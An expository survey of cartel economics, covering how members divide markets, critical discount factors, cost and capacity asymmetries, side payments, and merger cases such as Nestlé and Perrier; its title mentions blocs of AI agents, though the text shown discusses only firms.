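# Unequal and Changing Strength Among Cartel Members: Why Agreed Shares Break Down, and What It Means for Blocs of AI Agents

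## How a cartel shares out a market and keeps its members

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit output or keep prices high instead of competing. Firms have formed cartels in steel, sugar, diamonds, shipping and vitamins, and governments have formed them in oil, tin and coffee. Nearly all price-fixing agreements between private firms are now illegal in the United States and the European Union. Even in the decades when many European countries allowed cartels, members generally assumed that courts would not enforce the agreements. A cartel therefore lasts only as long as its members continue to find it profitable to keep the agreement.

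Sellers who compete push the price down towards cost. If they cut output together, the price rises, ideally to the level a monopolist would choose, where their combined profit is highest. But at that price every extra sale earns more than it costs, so every member wants to sell more. Members also differ in their costs, their capacity and how badly they need money now, and these differences change over time. Economists usually start from a market of identical firms and add the differences afterwards.

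### Price and shares

An agreed price fixes total sales, because buyers decide how much they will take at that price, but it doesn't fix how much each member sells. In *Collusion, Mergers, and Related Antitrust Issues*, a survey of recent research, Asker and Nocke (2021) point out that firms that agree only on a price leave the split to the market, while firms that agree on quantities can control it precisely. They suggest this is why quantity agreements are so common among sellers of commodities. The usual method is a quota, the amount or share of the total that one member may sell. The makers of lysine, an animal-feed additive, assigned output levels to each firm. Other cartels divide territories or customers. Asker and Nocke cite a review of 20 European Commission cartel decisions in which almost every cartel had some division of this kind.

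Even a cartel that discusses only price ends up dividing sales somehow. In the Quebec town of Victoriaville, the organiser of a petrol cartel let a low-cost chain and the big retail stores raise their prices later than everyone else, with delays ranging from under half an hour to five hours. In the meantime, drivers filled up at these cheaper stations. The delay worked as a side payment, a transfer that compensates a member for what the agreement costs it, although no cash changed hands.

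### Joining and staying

Any division of the market must meet two conditions, which Asker and Nocke state separately. The participation constraint is that a member earns at least as much inside the agreement as outside it, after the one-off cost of setting it up. The incentive constraint is that a member earns more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it and being punished. Confusingly, some economists call this second condition a participation constraint too. A division can meet one condition for a firm and fail the other. In January 1990, producers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, tried to fix prices, but one major producer refused to cooperate, and the scheme had collapsed by November without anyone having to cheat.

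A firm's outside option is what it would earn outside the cartel, which depends on what the others do without it. Asker and Nocke illustrate this with six identical firms that choose how much to produce. Profits depend on the size of the market, measured by A = (a − c)²/b, where demand is p = a − bq and unit cost is c. If all six compete, each earns A/49. If all six collude and share equally, each earns A/24, about twice as much, so every firm should join if the alternative is no cartel. But if one firm stays out and the other five still collude, the five earn A/45 each, a little more than they would by competing, and the outsider earns A/9, more than two and a half times what it would earn as the sixth member. Each firm would therefore like to be the outsider and can credibly ask for something extra in return for joining, even though the firms are identical.

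### Patience and punishment

The incentive constraint compares a gain now with losses later, so it depends on how much a firm values future profit. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of next period's profit, and it is higher for more patient firms. For a firm that can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period, δ = 1/(1 + R), so a rate of 5% gives a δ of about 0.95.

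Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work through the standard case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. Two firms sell the same good, have the same unit cost and compete on price. Buyers choose the cheaper firm, so without an agreement the firms undercut each other until the price equals cost and neither makes a profit. Under an agreement, they hold a higher price and split the resulting profit, Π per period, equally. Each promises to answer any breach by returning permanently to ordinary competition, a strategy known as grim trigger.

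A firm that keeps to the agreement earns Π/2 in every period. Discounted to today, that stream is worth (Π/2)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals Π/(2(1 − δ)). A firm that cheats shaves its price by a cent, takes the whole of Π once, and earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement pays if Π/(2(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or

δ ≥ 1/2.

With n firms each one's share falls to Π/n while the prize for cheating is still Π, and the same steps give

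δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This threshold, called the critical discount factor, is the lowest discount factor at which the agreement can hold. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. A higher threshold means a more fragile agreement.

Unequal shares raise the required discount factor further. A firm with a share s of the profit keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s, so the member with the smallest share is the first to defect. Two identical firms need a discount factor of at least 0.6 to sustain a 60–40 split, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Among n firms, any uneven split leaves at least one with less than 1/n, so an even split is the easiest to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into shares alone, because identical firms have no reason to split the market unevenly and unequal shares usually reflect underlying differences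 in cost or product.

The thresholds are useful for comparing markets, not for forecasting collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues use them to show that a feature of a market that raises the threshold makes collusion harder. In terms of interest rates, ten identical firms can collude as long as the rate is below about 11% per period. If firms reset prices monthly and the interest rate is 1% a month, the formula implies that a hundred firms can collude, which is hard to believe. It assumes that the other firms discover a breach within one period and that the market will go on unchanged for ever.

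When firms compete on price, grim trigger is the worst punishment a cartel can impose on a cheat, because a return to competition leaves the cheat with zero profit and a firm can always earn zero by closing. In other settings, harsher punishments may be possible. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* gives a more general result for cartels whose n members discount the future differently. If their average discount factor is below 1 − 1/n, they compete in every period, whatever threats they devise.

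A short, harsh punishment can sustain a cartel better than permanent competition when competition would leave the cheat with some profit. Suppose two firms choose quantities in the market of the six-firm example. Each earns A/9 when they compete, A/8 when they collude, and 9A/64 in the period when it cheats. Under grim trigger, the agreement needs a discount factor of at least 9/17, about 0.53. Suppose instead that both firms answer a breach with one period of glut, in which they together sell five sixths of the quantity that would drive the price down to cost, and then return to the cartel's output. If either holds back during the glut, they repeat it. The threshold falls to 9/32, about 0.28, because the glut pushes profits below the competitive level and the firms regain their collusive profits only by carrying it out.

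The harshest credible punishment, as economists call it, holds a firm that breaks the agreement to the lowest profit the others can impose while it is still in their interest to do so. Ivaldi and colleagues say that for retaliation to work, it must cost the breaker enough, and the others must still want to carry it out when the time comes. Some cartels aim the damage at one firm. In a European case, a group of shipping lines were said to have chartered "fighting ships" to sail head to head against a targeted rival. When firms' costs differ, it matters a good deal which punishment one assumes.

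### How cartels have ended

Much of this theory responds to George Stigler's 1964 argument that secret price-cutting was the main threat to any cartel. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed the empirical literature to see whether cartels really end that way. They drew on cross-section studies covering from a few dozen to more than a thousand cartels each, and used detailed case studies to assemble their own sample of 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, including bromine, diamonds and American railways.

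In the case studies, entry by outsiders ended just over a third of the episodes, more than any other cause. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter and troubled virtually every cartel in the sample. War ended about 15%, legal action ended a little over 10%, and cheating ended three episodes.

The older cross-section studies seem to show something different, attributing anywhere from 24% to 59% of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement". But that category covers both members who break an agreement by secretly selling over their quotas and members who no longer have an agreement because they cannot settle what the quotas should be. The two look alike from outside, since both tend to end in a price war. Case historians with access to company papers can sometimes tell them apart, and in the bromine and tea industries they found price wars that resulted from failed talks over terms.

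There is some reason to doubt the figure of three. Levenstein and Suslow chose their cases for the quality of the research, not at random, and historians tend to write about cartels that lasted long enough to leave records. Episodes in the sample lasted 14 years on average (the median was six), compared with averages of roughly four to ten years in the cross-section studies. The sample could easily be missing cartels that cheating destroyed within a few months. The split between entry and bargaining also depends partly on how cases were coded. If a cartel invited a newcomer in and then could not agree on its quota, the case counts as bargaining. The survey also leaves out state-run cartels such as OPEC, whose members want more than profit and have other means of enforcement. Its ranking of causes, with entry and bargaining well ahead of cheating, seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

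According to the survey, cheating matters much less than theory suggests because members of successful cartels put their effort into monitoring each other, which costs less than price wars. Some cartels sold everything through a joint agency, so no member had its own customers to offer secret discounts. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, the firms exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less than its quota the following year. Bromine producers settled violations with negotiated payments. American sugar refiners ran an institute where an accused firm could argue its innocence, and they mostly ignored breaches or matched them.

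These arrangements deal with members who deviate from the agreed terms, but the terms themselves have to be renegotiated when they no longer suit the market. *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes a cartel whose members all pass the incentive test when they sign but fail it later because of an unforeseen shock. The paper tests this idea on 72 international cartels convicted since 1990. Cartels that had allocated markets among their members were significantly less likely to break up, and bad macroeconomic shocks shortened a cartel's expected life. Antitrust action ended roughly 80% of the cartels, though, so the sample offers limited evidence on why cartels break up on their own.

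### Agreeing comes before policing

For identical firms, equal shares are the obvious way to divide the market. They look fair and, by the arithmetic above, are also the easiest to enforce. Unequal firms have no obvious division. Their costs lead them to prefer different prices, and equal shares may leave the strongest member worse off than it would be alone. Any other split gives members reason to argue over how unequal the shares should be.

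Suppose a large firm and a small firm can earn 100 a year between them by colluding, while competing would earn the large firm 40 and the small one 10. The participation constraint then allows any split that gives the large firm between 40 and 90. Suppose also that a firm that cheats takes the whole 100 for one year, after which both compete permanently, and that both have a discount factor of 0.8. Cheating is then worth as much to the large firm as a steady 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 a year, so it needs at least that much to stay loyal. The small firm needs at least 28. Policing can therefore protect any split that gives the large firm between 52 and 72, but it doesn't determine which one the firms choose. Either firm may hold out for more of the remaining 20, even if the delay costs both of them money.

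Suppose they settle on 60 to 40. Later the large firm's position improves, so that it would earn 60 by competing and now needs 68 to stay loyal. The old split fails, but 70 to 30 would still satisfy both firms. To save the cartel, they must move between 8 and 12 points from the small firm to the large one, even though the small firm has done nothing wrong. If the large firm could have earned 70 by competing, the firms would have needed at least 76 and 28, which add up to more than 100, so no split would have held.

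Unequal firms sometimes never reach an agreement. Between 1933 and 1935, the National Industrial Recovery Act let American industries write codes of fair competition that were in effect exempt from antitrust law, and many industries used them to collude. According to one study that Levenstein and Suslow cite, the macaroni makers still could not agree, because the price that suited the large, low-cost producers was far from the one that suited the small, high-cost ones.

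## Unequal costs and the dispute over quotas

The macaroni makers disagreed over price because a seller's best price depends on what its goods cost to make. Raising the price drives away some customers, and a firm that earns little on each sale loses less when they go. High-cost firms therefore want a higher price than low-cost firms. The two also disagree over quotas, because the cheapest way to supply the market is to let the low-cost firm make everything, which leaves the other members with no income.

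In a made-up market, buyers take 100 − p units at a price p and always go to the cheaper seller. Firm 1 makes a unit for 20 and firm 2 makes one for 40. Alone in the market, firm 1 would charge 60, sell 40 units and earn 1,600. Firm 2 alone would charge 70, sell 30 units and earn 900. When they compete, firm 1 charges just under 40, which firm 2 can't match without a loss. Firm 1 sells about 60 units and earns about 1,200, while firm 2 earns nothing.

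Under competition, firm 1 therefore already earns three quarters of the most that any cartel could earn here. A cartel can add only 400, and firm 2 will want some of it.

### Who should make the goods

In 1947 Patinkin described a cartel that behaves like a monopolist with several plants, moving output among them until the last unit costs the same to make at each. Under this plan, firm 1 would make everything in the 20-and-40 market. Bain answered in 1948 that high-cost members might earn less inside the cartel than by competing, so the plan would fail unless the other members paid them.

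*Partial collusion in an asymmetric duopoly* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2012) quantifies Bain's point with a model of two firms that choose quantities. Making q units costs c × q², so each extra unit costs more than the last and both firms stay in business when they compete. The efficient firm's c is 1. Once the other firm's c exceeds about 1.55, that firm earns less under the plan that maximises joint profit than it would by competing, so the firms cannot sustain the agreement however patient they are. Rothschild (1999) had already found, also for firms that choose quantities, that joint profit maximisation becomes less likely as costs diverge.

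Such firms can still settle for a weaker agreement. In Escrihuela-Villar's model, each firm maximises its own profit plus a fraction α of the other's, where α = 0 is ordinary competition and α = 1 is full joint maximisation. With the high-cost firm's c at 2, the firms can sustain α = 0.5 if the discount factor is at least 0.65. Sufficiently patient firms can always sustain some α above zero, however unequal their costs. The high-cost firm limits how high α can go, because its profit peaks at an α below 1. Beyond that point, its quota is too small for the higher price to make up for the lost sales.

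### Dividing sales without payments

In the 20-and-40 market, each unit of sales that moves from firm 1 to firm 2 at a price of 60 lowers firm 1's profit by 40 and raises firm 2's by only 20. If firm 1 makes a share s of the sales, it earns 1,600s and firm 2 earns 800(1 − s). Firm 1 earns 1,200 by competing, so it will join only if it gets at least 75% of sales. An even split would give it 800. Firm 2 earns nothing by competing, so it would gain from any share.

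Keeping both firms loyal takes more. Under grim trigger, either firm can shave the price and take all the sales for one period, after which firm 1 earns 1,200 a period and firm 2 earns nothing. Cheating is then worth a steady 1,600(1 − δ) + 1,200δ a period to firm 1 and 800(1 − δ) to firm 2. Firm 1 stays if

1,600s ≥ 1,600 − 400δ, or s ≥ 1 − δ/4,

and firm 2 stays if

800(1 − s) ≥ 800(1 − δ), or s ≤ δ.

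Both conditions can hold only if δ ≥ 1 − δ/4, which gives δ ≥ 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the only workable split is 80–20, with firm 1 earning 1,280 and firm 2 earning 160. No other price lowers this threshold, because a lower price leaves less profit to share, and a higher one makes firm 1's share worth less while firm 1 could still earn 1,600 by cheating. Two firms with equal costs need a discount factor of only 0.5.

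### Which division firms choose

More patient firms have some choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, they can enforce any split that gives firm 1 between 77.5% and 90% of sales. Theorists need a rule to predict which split the firms will pick.

Schmalensee (1987) applied several rules to firms that choose quantities, and found that a leader with a large cost advantage has relatively little to gain from colluding. Miklós-Thal (2008) notes in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* that Schmalensee did not examine whether the firms would keep to the chosen deal. Bae (1987) did, using a rule from Friedman (1971) called balanced temptation. It picks the split at which every firm has the same gain from cheating relative to the loss that follows, and so the same critical discount factor. At a price of 60, if firm 1's share of sales is s, its critical discount factor is 4(1 − s) and firm 2's is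 s, so the two are equal when firm 1 has 80% of sales. This split can be sustained at a lower discount factor than any other, but the rule takes no direct account of how much each firm could gain by holding out.

*The Determination of Price and Output Quotas in a Heterogeneous Cartel* (Harrington, 1991) models bargaining power with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the firms' gains over what each would earn without one. The paper considers only deals that the firms would keep, and finds that the agreed price is higher than the low-cost firm would charge as a monopolist. In the market with costs of 20 and 40, if the firms are very patient, the price is about 62 and firm 1 gets about 88% of sales. Firm 1 earns roughly 1,398 and firm 2 roughly 104.

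The price rises above 60 because a slightly higher price is a cheap way for firm 1 to compensate firm 2 when it can't pay it directly. Between 60 and 62, the profit firm 1 would make on the whole market falls from 1,600 to 1,596, while firm 2's rises from 800 to 836. Harrington also finds that once the cost gap is wide enough, raising the high-cost firm's cost further lowers the agreed price. In the example, the price is about 61.7 if firm 2's cost is 30, 62.1 if it is 40, and 61.5 if it is 50. This is probably because firm 1 earns more by competing against a higher-cost rival, so it compromises less.

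Firm 1's bargaining strength makes the deal harder to enforce. Firm 1 gets 88% because it would do well without an agreement, but firm 2, with the remaining 12%, will cheat unless the discount factor is at least 0.88. If the firms are less patient than that, firm 1 has to give firm 2 more than firm 2 could have won by bargaining.

### Paying the high-cost firm to stay out

Side payments separate the question of who makes the goods from the question of who earns the profit. Suppose firm 1 makes all the sales at 60 and, at the end of each period in which firm 2 has stayed out, pays it an amount T. Firm 1 can cheat by keeping the money, after which the firms compete. It pays if T ≤ 400δ. Firm 2 can cheat by undercutting, which earns it 800 once and costs it the payment from then on. It stays out if T ≥ 800(1 − δ). The two conditions are compatible if 400δ ≥ 800(1 − δ), or

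δ ≥ 2/3.

At that threshold the payment is about 267 and firm 1 keeps 1,333. Both firms do better than under the 80–20 split, because giving firm 2 a share no longer reduces the 1,600 total. A lower price reduces the threshold a little further, since firm 2 then gains less by undercutting. At a price of 50, a discount factor of 0.625 is enough.

Bargaining may not produce a payment that keeps firm 2 in the agreement, though. *Profit-Sharing vs Price-Fixing Collusion with Heterogeneous Firms* (Hattori, 2021) lets two firms with unequal costs negotiate the payment, and they split the gain from colluding equally. In the 20-and-40 market, each gains 200. Firm 2 would otherwise earn nothing, so a payment of 200 is more than enough to bring it in, but it keeps firm 2 from undercutting only if the discount factor is at least 0.75.

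The timing of the payment also matters. If firm 1 pays at the start of each period, it gains nothing by withholding the money, because firm 2 can undercut it at once. But firm 2 can take the payment and undercut anyway, so it needs a discount factor of 0.8. Hattori therefore distinguishes a payment that secures an agreement from one that also sustains it, which may have to be larger.

The firms may even disagree about whether to use payments. Hattori compares a payment scheme with a plain agreement to charge the same price, under which buyers divide evenly between the firms. In one of his examples, demand is 20 − p and the unit costs are 1 and 3. The low-cost firm earns about 62 a period with payments and 45 under the common price, while the high-cost firm earns about 28 with payments and 36 under the common price. The high-cost firm therefore prefers the common price, even though payments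 give the larger total. When the firms are equally patient, the payment scheme is also easier to sustain, with a patience threshold of 0.61 against 0.80. In the 20-and-40 market, firm 1 would reject a common price with even sales because it could never earn more than 800 from half the market.

Antitrust law typically prohibits such payments, and they leave evidence, but some cartels make them anyway. Miklós-Thal cites dairies that rigged bids to supply milk to schools in Florida and compensated one another for not bidding. In New York, an undercover detective posing as a rubbish-hauling executive paid more than $790,000 in dues to the hauliers' associations and in compensation to other firms. The lysine and citric acid makers also bought from one another, but they did so to correct breaches of their quotas, not to pay an inefficient firm to produce less.

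Firms can also compensate each other without cash. If two firms compete in several markets and each has the lower cost in some of them, each can take the markets where its cost is lower. In a single market they can take turns. In an example from Miklós-Thal, two firms with a discount factor of 0.75 alternate, each making all the sales at its own monopoly price in its turn. In the 20-and-40 market, with firm 1 going first, this is worth as much as a steady profit of 914 for firm 1 and 386 for firm 2. The best fixed price, with sales divided in the same 4-to-3 proportions, would give them only about 896 and 378. Firm 1 earns 1,200 by competing, so it would still reject equal turns and would need roughly three in every four.

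### Harsher punishments

The thresholds of 0.8 and two thirds assume grim trigger, which is a mild punishment for firm 1 because it can cheat and then go back to earning 1,200. Miklós-Thal's main argument is that the other firms can credibly punish the low-cost firm as severely as they can punish any other firm. If so, the standard view that a low-cost firm has less to fear from retaliation depends on assuming that firms use a weaker punishment than they could.

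Her argument relies on the market having more than one competitive equilibrium. If firm 1 cheats, both firms post a price of 20 from then on, and every buyer chooses firm 1, which sells 80 units at cost and earns nothing. Firm 1 can't escape by raising its price, because the buyers would go to firm 2. Firm 2 sells nothing at 20, so it loses nothing by posting that price. If firm 2 cheats, the firms go back to the usual competitive price of 40 and firm 2 earns nothing. Neither firm can gain by departing from either punishment, so both threats are credible.

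Because a firm that cheats earns zero profit afterwards, the incentive constraints at prices up to 60 are the same as for identical firms, and the critical discount factor for some collusion is again 0.5. This holds whenever firm 2's cost is below firm 1's monopoly price. With more firms, the threshold depends on how many could profitably undercut the cartel. If a third firm with a cost of 50 joined the example, the threshold would be 0.5 for prices up to 50 and two thirds for prices between 50 and 60, because the third firm would need a share of sales too at prices above 50. Unequal costs can therefore make a lower price easier to sustain than the monopoly price.

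The firms may also want an efficient agreement, meaning that no other deal would make one of them better off without hurting the other. In that case, unequal costs do raise the threshold when side payments are impossible. If both firms sell, an efficient price must be above 60, since a small rise from 60 helps firm 2 and costs firm 1 almost nothing. But at any price above 60, firm 1 gains from cheating in two ways, by taking firm 2's sales and by returning to the price it prefers. The effect is tiny in the 20-and-40 market, where the threshold for efficient collusion is about 0.506 and the price is about 66.

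A bigger problem is that firm 1 may not want such a deal. At a discount factor of 0.5, the only enforceable split is even. At a price of 60, firm 1 earns 800 from it, 400 less than it earns by competing. The agreement is enforceable because any firm that leaves it faces the zero-profit punishment, but firm 1 has no reason to enter it. Miklós-Thal recognises that firms could become locked into an arrangement that leaves some worse off than they would be without collusion. She analyses which agreements firms can sustain and leaves open how they choose one.

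If firm 1 must earn at least 1,200, it needs 75% of sales, and firm 2 will accept the other 25% only if the discount factor is at least 0.75. In that case, the harsher punishment lowers the minimum discount factor only from 0.8 to 0.75.

With side payments and the harshest credible punishment, the lowest discount factor that sustains a price of 60 is one third, compared with 0.5 for identical firms. At prices close to 40, some collusion is possible at any positive discount factor. This is because an inefficient firm shares in firm 1's low costs while it is loyal, but has to rely on its own high costs if it cheats. Firm 2 earns 800 by undercutting a price of 60, whereas a firm with a cost of 20 would earn 1,600. Miklós-Thal concludes that cost differences generally make collusion easier when firms can pay each other. The abstract of the published version, *Optimal collusion under cost asymmetry*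 (2011), omits the word "generally".

Firm 1's outside option also weakens this result. At the threshold of one third, firm 1 pays firm 2 about 533 and keeps 1,067, which is again less than it would earn by competing. The table gives the critical discount factor at a price of 60 when firm 1's cost is 20 and firm 1 must earn at least what it would by competing.

| Firm 2's unit cost | Grim trigger, no payments | Grim trigger, payments | Harshest punishment, no payments | Harshest punishment, payments |
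|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Payments lower the threshold in every row where costs differ, which supports using side payments as a remedy. Cost differences make collusion easier only in the last column, and only while the gap is small. With firm 2's cost at 50, firm 1 earns 1,500 by competing and will pay firm 2 at most 100 to stay out, so firm 2 has to be very patient to accept. Miklós-Thal points out that under grim trigger with payments, a cost gap reduces what the inefficient firm gains by cheating but also gives the efficient firm less to fear from competition. In this market the second effect is always stronger.

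### Would firm 2 really price below its cost?

To punish firm 1, firm 2 must offer goods for 20 that cost it 40 to make. Firm 2 loses nothing as long as every buyer chooses firm 1. If buyers split evenly between the firms, firm 2 would lose 20 on each of 40 units, or 800 a period. A price of 20 can never earn firm 2 more than a price of 40, and it can earn much less. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominated, and in this kind of market they commonly dismiss equilibria that depend on one as implausible.

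Miklós-Thal has two replies. With three or more firms, only one of them needs to hold the price down at any time, so the punishers can take turns and none has to play a dominated strategy in every period. With two firms, firm 2 can price below its cost for a short initial phase, after which the firms return to colluding, provided they are patient enough to sustain some collusion at all. The quantity example in the previous section has the same structure, with a glut followed by renewed cooperation.

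The second reply is stronger because it lets firm 2 gain by carrying out the punishment. Taking turns spreads the risk among the punishers but doesn't remove it, since one of them still has to offer goods below cost and trust buyers to go elsewhere. Firm 1 earns zero during the punishment, so it loses nothing by raising its price, and that would send every buyer to firm 2, which would lose 20 a unit. The low thresholds are possible if firms can coordinate on an elaborate punishment, but a group that can only threaten to go back to competing is closer to the grim-trigger columns of the table.

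### Evidence from cartels and the laboratory

Eckbo (1976), cited by Escrihuela-Villar, found that in some real cartels the high-cost members' costs were more than 50% above those of the low-cost members. Eckbo and Griffin (1989) also found that cartels of similar-sized firms were better able to raise prices. Firms can differ in size for reasons other than cost, such as capacity, so this is only indirect evidence about costs.

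Researchers can vary costs in a laboratory while keeping everything else the same. Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992) ran a duopoly experiment and found that players were more likely to cooperate when they had the same production costs. This fits the standard view, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations of why unequal costs cause trouble. Players with different costs may never agree on a division, or they may agree on one that a player then finds it profitable to break.

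## Unequal capacity, the power to punish and the race to expand

In the 20-and-40 market, either firm could supply every buyer. Most real firms can't, because their factories are too small. A firm with limited capacity gains less by cheating, since it can take only as many customers as it can serve. It also has less power to punish a rival that cheats, because a price war hurts the rival only if the firms waging it have enough spare capacity to supply the rival's customers.

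### Equal and unequal capacities

Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 1 for it, and production costs nothing. Two firms can each make up to 60 units. If they collude at a price of 1 and split the market evenly, each earns 50. A firm that cuts its price slightly sells 60 units and earns almost 60.

Without an agreement, the price doesn't fall to zero. Each firm can always charge 1 and sell to the 40 buyers its rival can't serve, so it never charges less than 40/60, or about 0.67. Below that price, even selling all 60 units would earn less than 40. In the one-shot equilibrium, the firms vary their prices unpredictably between 0.67 and 1, and each earns 40 on average. If they return to this competition after a breach, a firm stays loyal when

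50 ≥ 60(1 − δ) + 40δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

Now suppose one firm can make 90 units and the other 30. Total capacity is still 120, but the large firm can always sell to the 70 buyers the small firm can't serve. It never charges less than 70/90, or about 0.78, so the small firm can price just below that and sell all 30 of its units for about 23. These are the one-shot equilibrium profits, 70 and about 23. If the cartel divides sales in proportion to capacity, the large firm gets 75 and the small firm 25. The large firm stays loyal when

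75 ≥ 90(1 − δ) + 70δ, or δ ≥ 0.75.

The small firm's condition, 25 ≥ 30(1 − δ) + 23.3δ, gives the same threshold. No other split lowers it under this punishment, because taking sales from either firm makes that firm more tempted to cheat. The large firm gains 15 once by cheating and then loses only 5 a period, whereas with equal capacities each firm gains 10 once and then loses 10 a period.

Adding the same capacity to both firms doesn't change the threshold. If both could make 80 units, cheating would earn a firm an extra 30 once, and the return to competition would cost it 30 a period, so the threshold would still be 0.5.

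Unequal firms also have less reason to form a cartel here. Without one, the firms with capacities of 90 and 30 together earn about 93 of the 100 that the market can yield, compared with 80 for the equal firms. Buyers therefore gain little when unequal firms fail to collude.

### Whether harsher punishments close the gap

Miklós-Thal's harsher punishments work because the high-cost firm could serve every buyer if its rival raised prices. A firm that can make only 30 units can't threaten a rival that can make 90 in this way. The large firm can always earn 70, and it already earns no more than that under ordinary competition. Fonseca and Normann (2008), in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, point out that harsher punishments therefore don't lower the threshold as long as shares are proportional to capacity.

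The small firm is more exposed to punishment. It earns 23 under competition, but its guaranteed profit is only 10, from the buyers left over when the large firm sells 90 units. If the large firm could limit the small firm's profit to 10 after a breach, the small firm would accept a smaller share, and an 80–20 split would hold at a discount factor of 0.5, the same as for equal firms.

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003) prove in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* that this threat isn't credible. To hold the small firm to 10, the large firm would have to start the punishment with a price of a third or less, since the small firm could undercut any higher price and earn more than 10 on its 30 units. The large firm would then earn at most 30 in that period. Even if it sold all 90 units at full price in every later period, at a discount factor of 0.5 its profits would be worth the same as a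 steady 60 per period, less than the 70 it could earn by refusing to take part. More generally, they show that if n firms can together make less than n/(n − 1) times what buyers want, unequal capacities raise the threshold above 1/n when the smallest firm has less than (1 − 1/n) of the largest firm's capacity. For two firms that fraction is one half, and the small firm here has only a third of the large firm's capacity.

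A milder version of the threat helps a little. Suppose the discount factor is 0.72 and the firms split sales 77–23. If the large firm cheats, they return to competition for good. If the small firm cheats, both charge 0.6 for one period, in which the large firm sells 90 units and the small firm 10, and then they return to 77–23. The large firm earns less during the punishment period, but carrying out the punishment is still worth as much to it as earning 70.6 every period, slightly more than the 70 it could earn by refusing. For the small firm, accepting the punishment is worth 18.2 per period, while repeatedly undercutting the price of 0.6 would earn it only 18. Cheating is then worth about 75.6 to the large firm and 21.5 to the small firm, less than the 77 and 23 they earn under the agreement, so both keep to it. Punishments harsher than a return to competition can therefore lower the threshold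 from 0.75 to 0.72 or somewhat below, but never to 0.5.

Lambson (1994) found a similar pattern in a more general model. According to Compte and colleagues, the harshest credible punishments in his model reduce the largest firm to its guaranteed profit but leave smaller firms with more than theirs unless all the firms are very patient.

### When the other firms can fill the market

In 1990, Davidson and Deneckere found that unequal capacities make collusion harder for two firms that use grim trigger. Compte and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of firms, assuming that each firm keeps a constant share of sales, even during punishments. If the largest firm's rivals together can't serve the whole market, the critical discount factor is the largest firm's capacity divided by total capacity. For the firms with capacities of 90 and 30, that is 90/120, or 0.75.

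If each firm's rivals can together serve the whole market, a price war can drive every firm's profit to zero, and the critical discount factor depends only on total capacity. It equals 1 − M/K, where M is the number of buyers and K is total capacity, counting each firm's capacity only up to M. With 100 buyers, the critical discount factor is 0.44 for three firms with 60 units each. It is the same for firms with 80, 50 and 50, because the smaller two can still serve everyone. It rises to 0.56 for firms with 100, 40 and 40, because the smaller two can serve only 80 buyers.

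Unequal capacities can even help a cartel when total capacity is more than twice the size of the market. In a market of 100 units, three firms with 80 units each have a threshold of 0.58. If one firm has 140 units and the others have 50 each, the threshold falls to 0.5, because the large firm can't use its last 40 units to steal customers and the two small firms can still serve every buyer.

*Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* applies this rule to Nestlé's bid for Perrier, the largest seller of bottled water in France. Nestlé notified the European Commission of the bid in February 1992 and planned to sell Volvic, one of Perrier's springs, to BSN, the third big producer. The French market was about 5.25 billion litres a year. Compte and colleagues estimated from the Commission's published decision that Perrier could bottle more than 13.7 billion litres a year, and Nestlé and BSN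 1.8 billion each. Perrier could therefore supply the whole country, while its two rivals together could supply about two thirds of it.

The estimated critical discount factor was 0.59 before the merger. If Nestlé bought Perrier and kept Volvic, it would rise to 0.75, making collusion harder to sustain because BSN alone would have little power to retaliate. If Volvic went to BSN, each firm could supply the whole market and the threshold would fall to 0.50, the most favourable outcome for collusion. The Commission allowed the merger and the Volvic sale on condition that Nestlé also sold brands and 3 billion litres of capacity to a new competitor. The threshold would then be 0.61, so by this measure the firms could collude about as easily as before the merger.

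Compte and colleagues rely on the ranking of these thresholds more than on their exact values, and they leave out local producers, who make about a quarter of sales. A bigger limitation is that a high threshold doesn't imply low prices. If Nestlé had kept Volvic, BSN could have served only about a third of buyers. The same calculation as in the 90 and 30 example shows that the two firms would have earned about 88% of the monopoly profit without colluding. Olczak (2009), in *Unilateral versus coordinated effects*, re-examines the merger with a model in which collusion sometimes breaks down. He finds that consumers can be better off with collusion that breaks down often than with one firm whose market power lasts.

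### Small firms that stay outside

These models assume that every firm joins the cartel. Bos and Harrington's *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (2010) lets each firm choose whether to join. It assumes that any one firm's rivals together have enough capacity to supply the whole market at a price equal to cost, so no firm makes a profit in a price war. Cartel members share sales in proportion to capacity. Outsiders charge slightly less than the cartel and sell everything they can make.

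A firm that joins a cartel gives up some of its sales in return for a higher price. A very small firm barely affects the price, so it stays out, while a large firm has more reason to join. If the firms are patient enough, some group of the largest firms can always form a stable cartel, one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

In one of their examples, rescaled here, buyers take 100 − p units at a price p, and production is free. Two firms can make 40 units each, three can make 20 each and three can make 10 each. The two largest firms form the cartel. The outsiders sell all 90 units they can make, so the cartel does best by charging 5 and selling 5 units. Each member earns 12.5, while an outsider with half a member's capacity earns 100. The members stay because the price would fall to zero if either left.

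Suppose two of the 20-unit firms merge. The merged firm earns 200 if it stays out of the cartel. If it joins, the cartel controls 120 units instead of 80, and the firm earns about 208. It therefore joins, and the price rises fivefold to 25 even though total capacity hasn't changed. In simulations with seven to ten firms, Bos and Harrington found that mergers between two medium-sized firms usually raised prices the most, while mergers between the largest firms had almost no effect.

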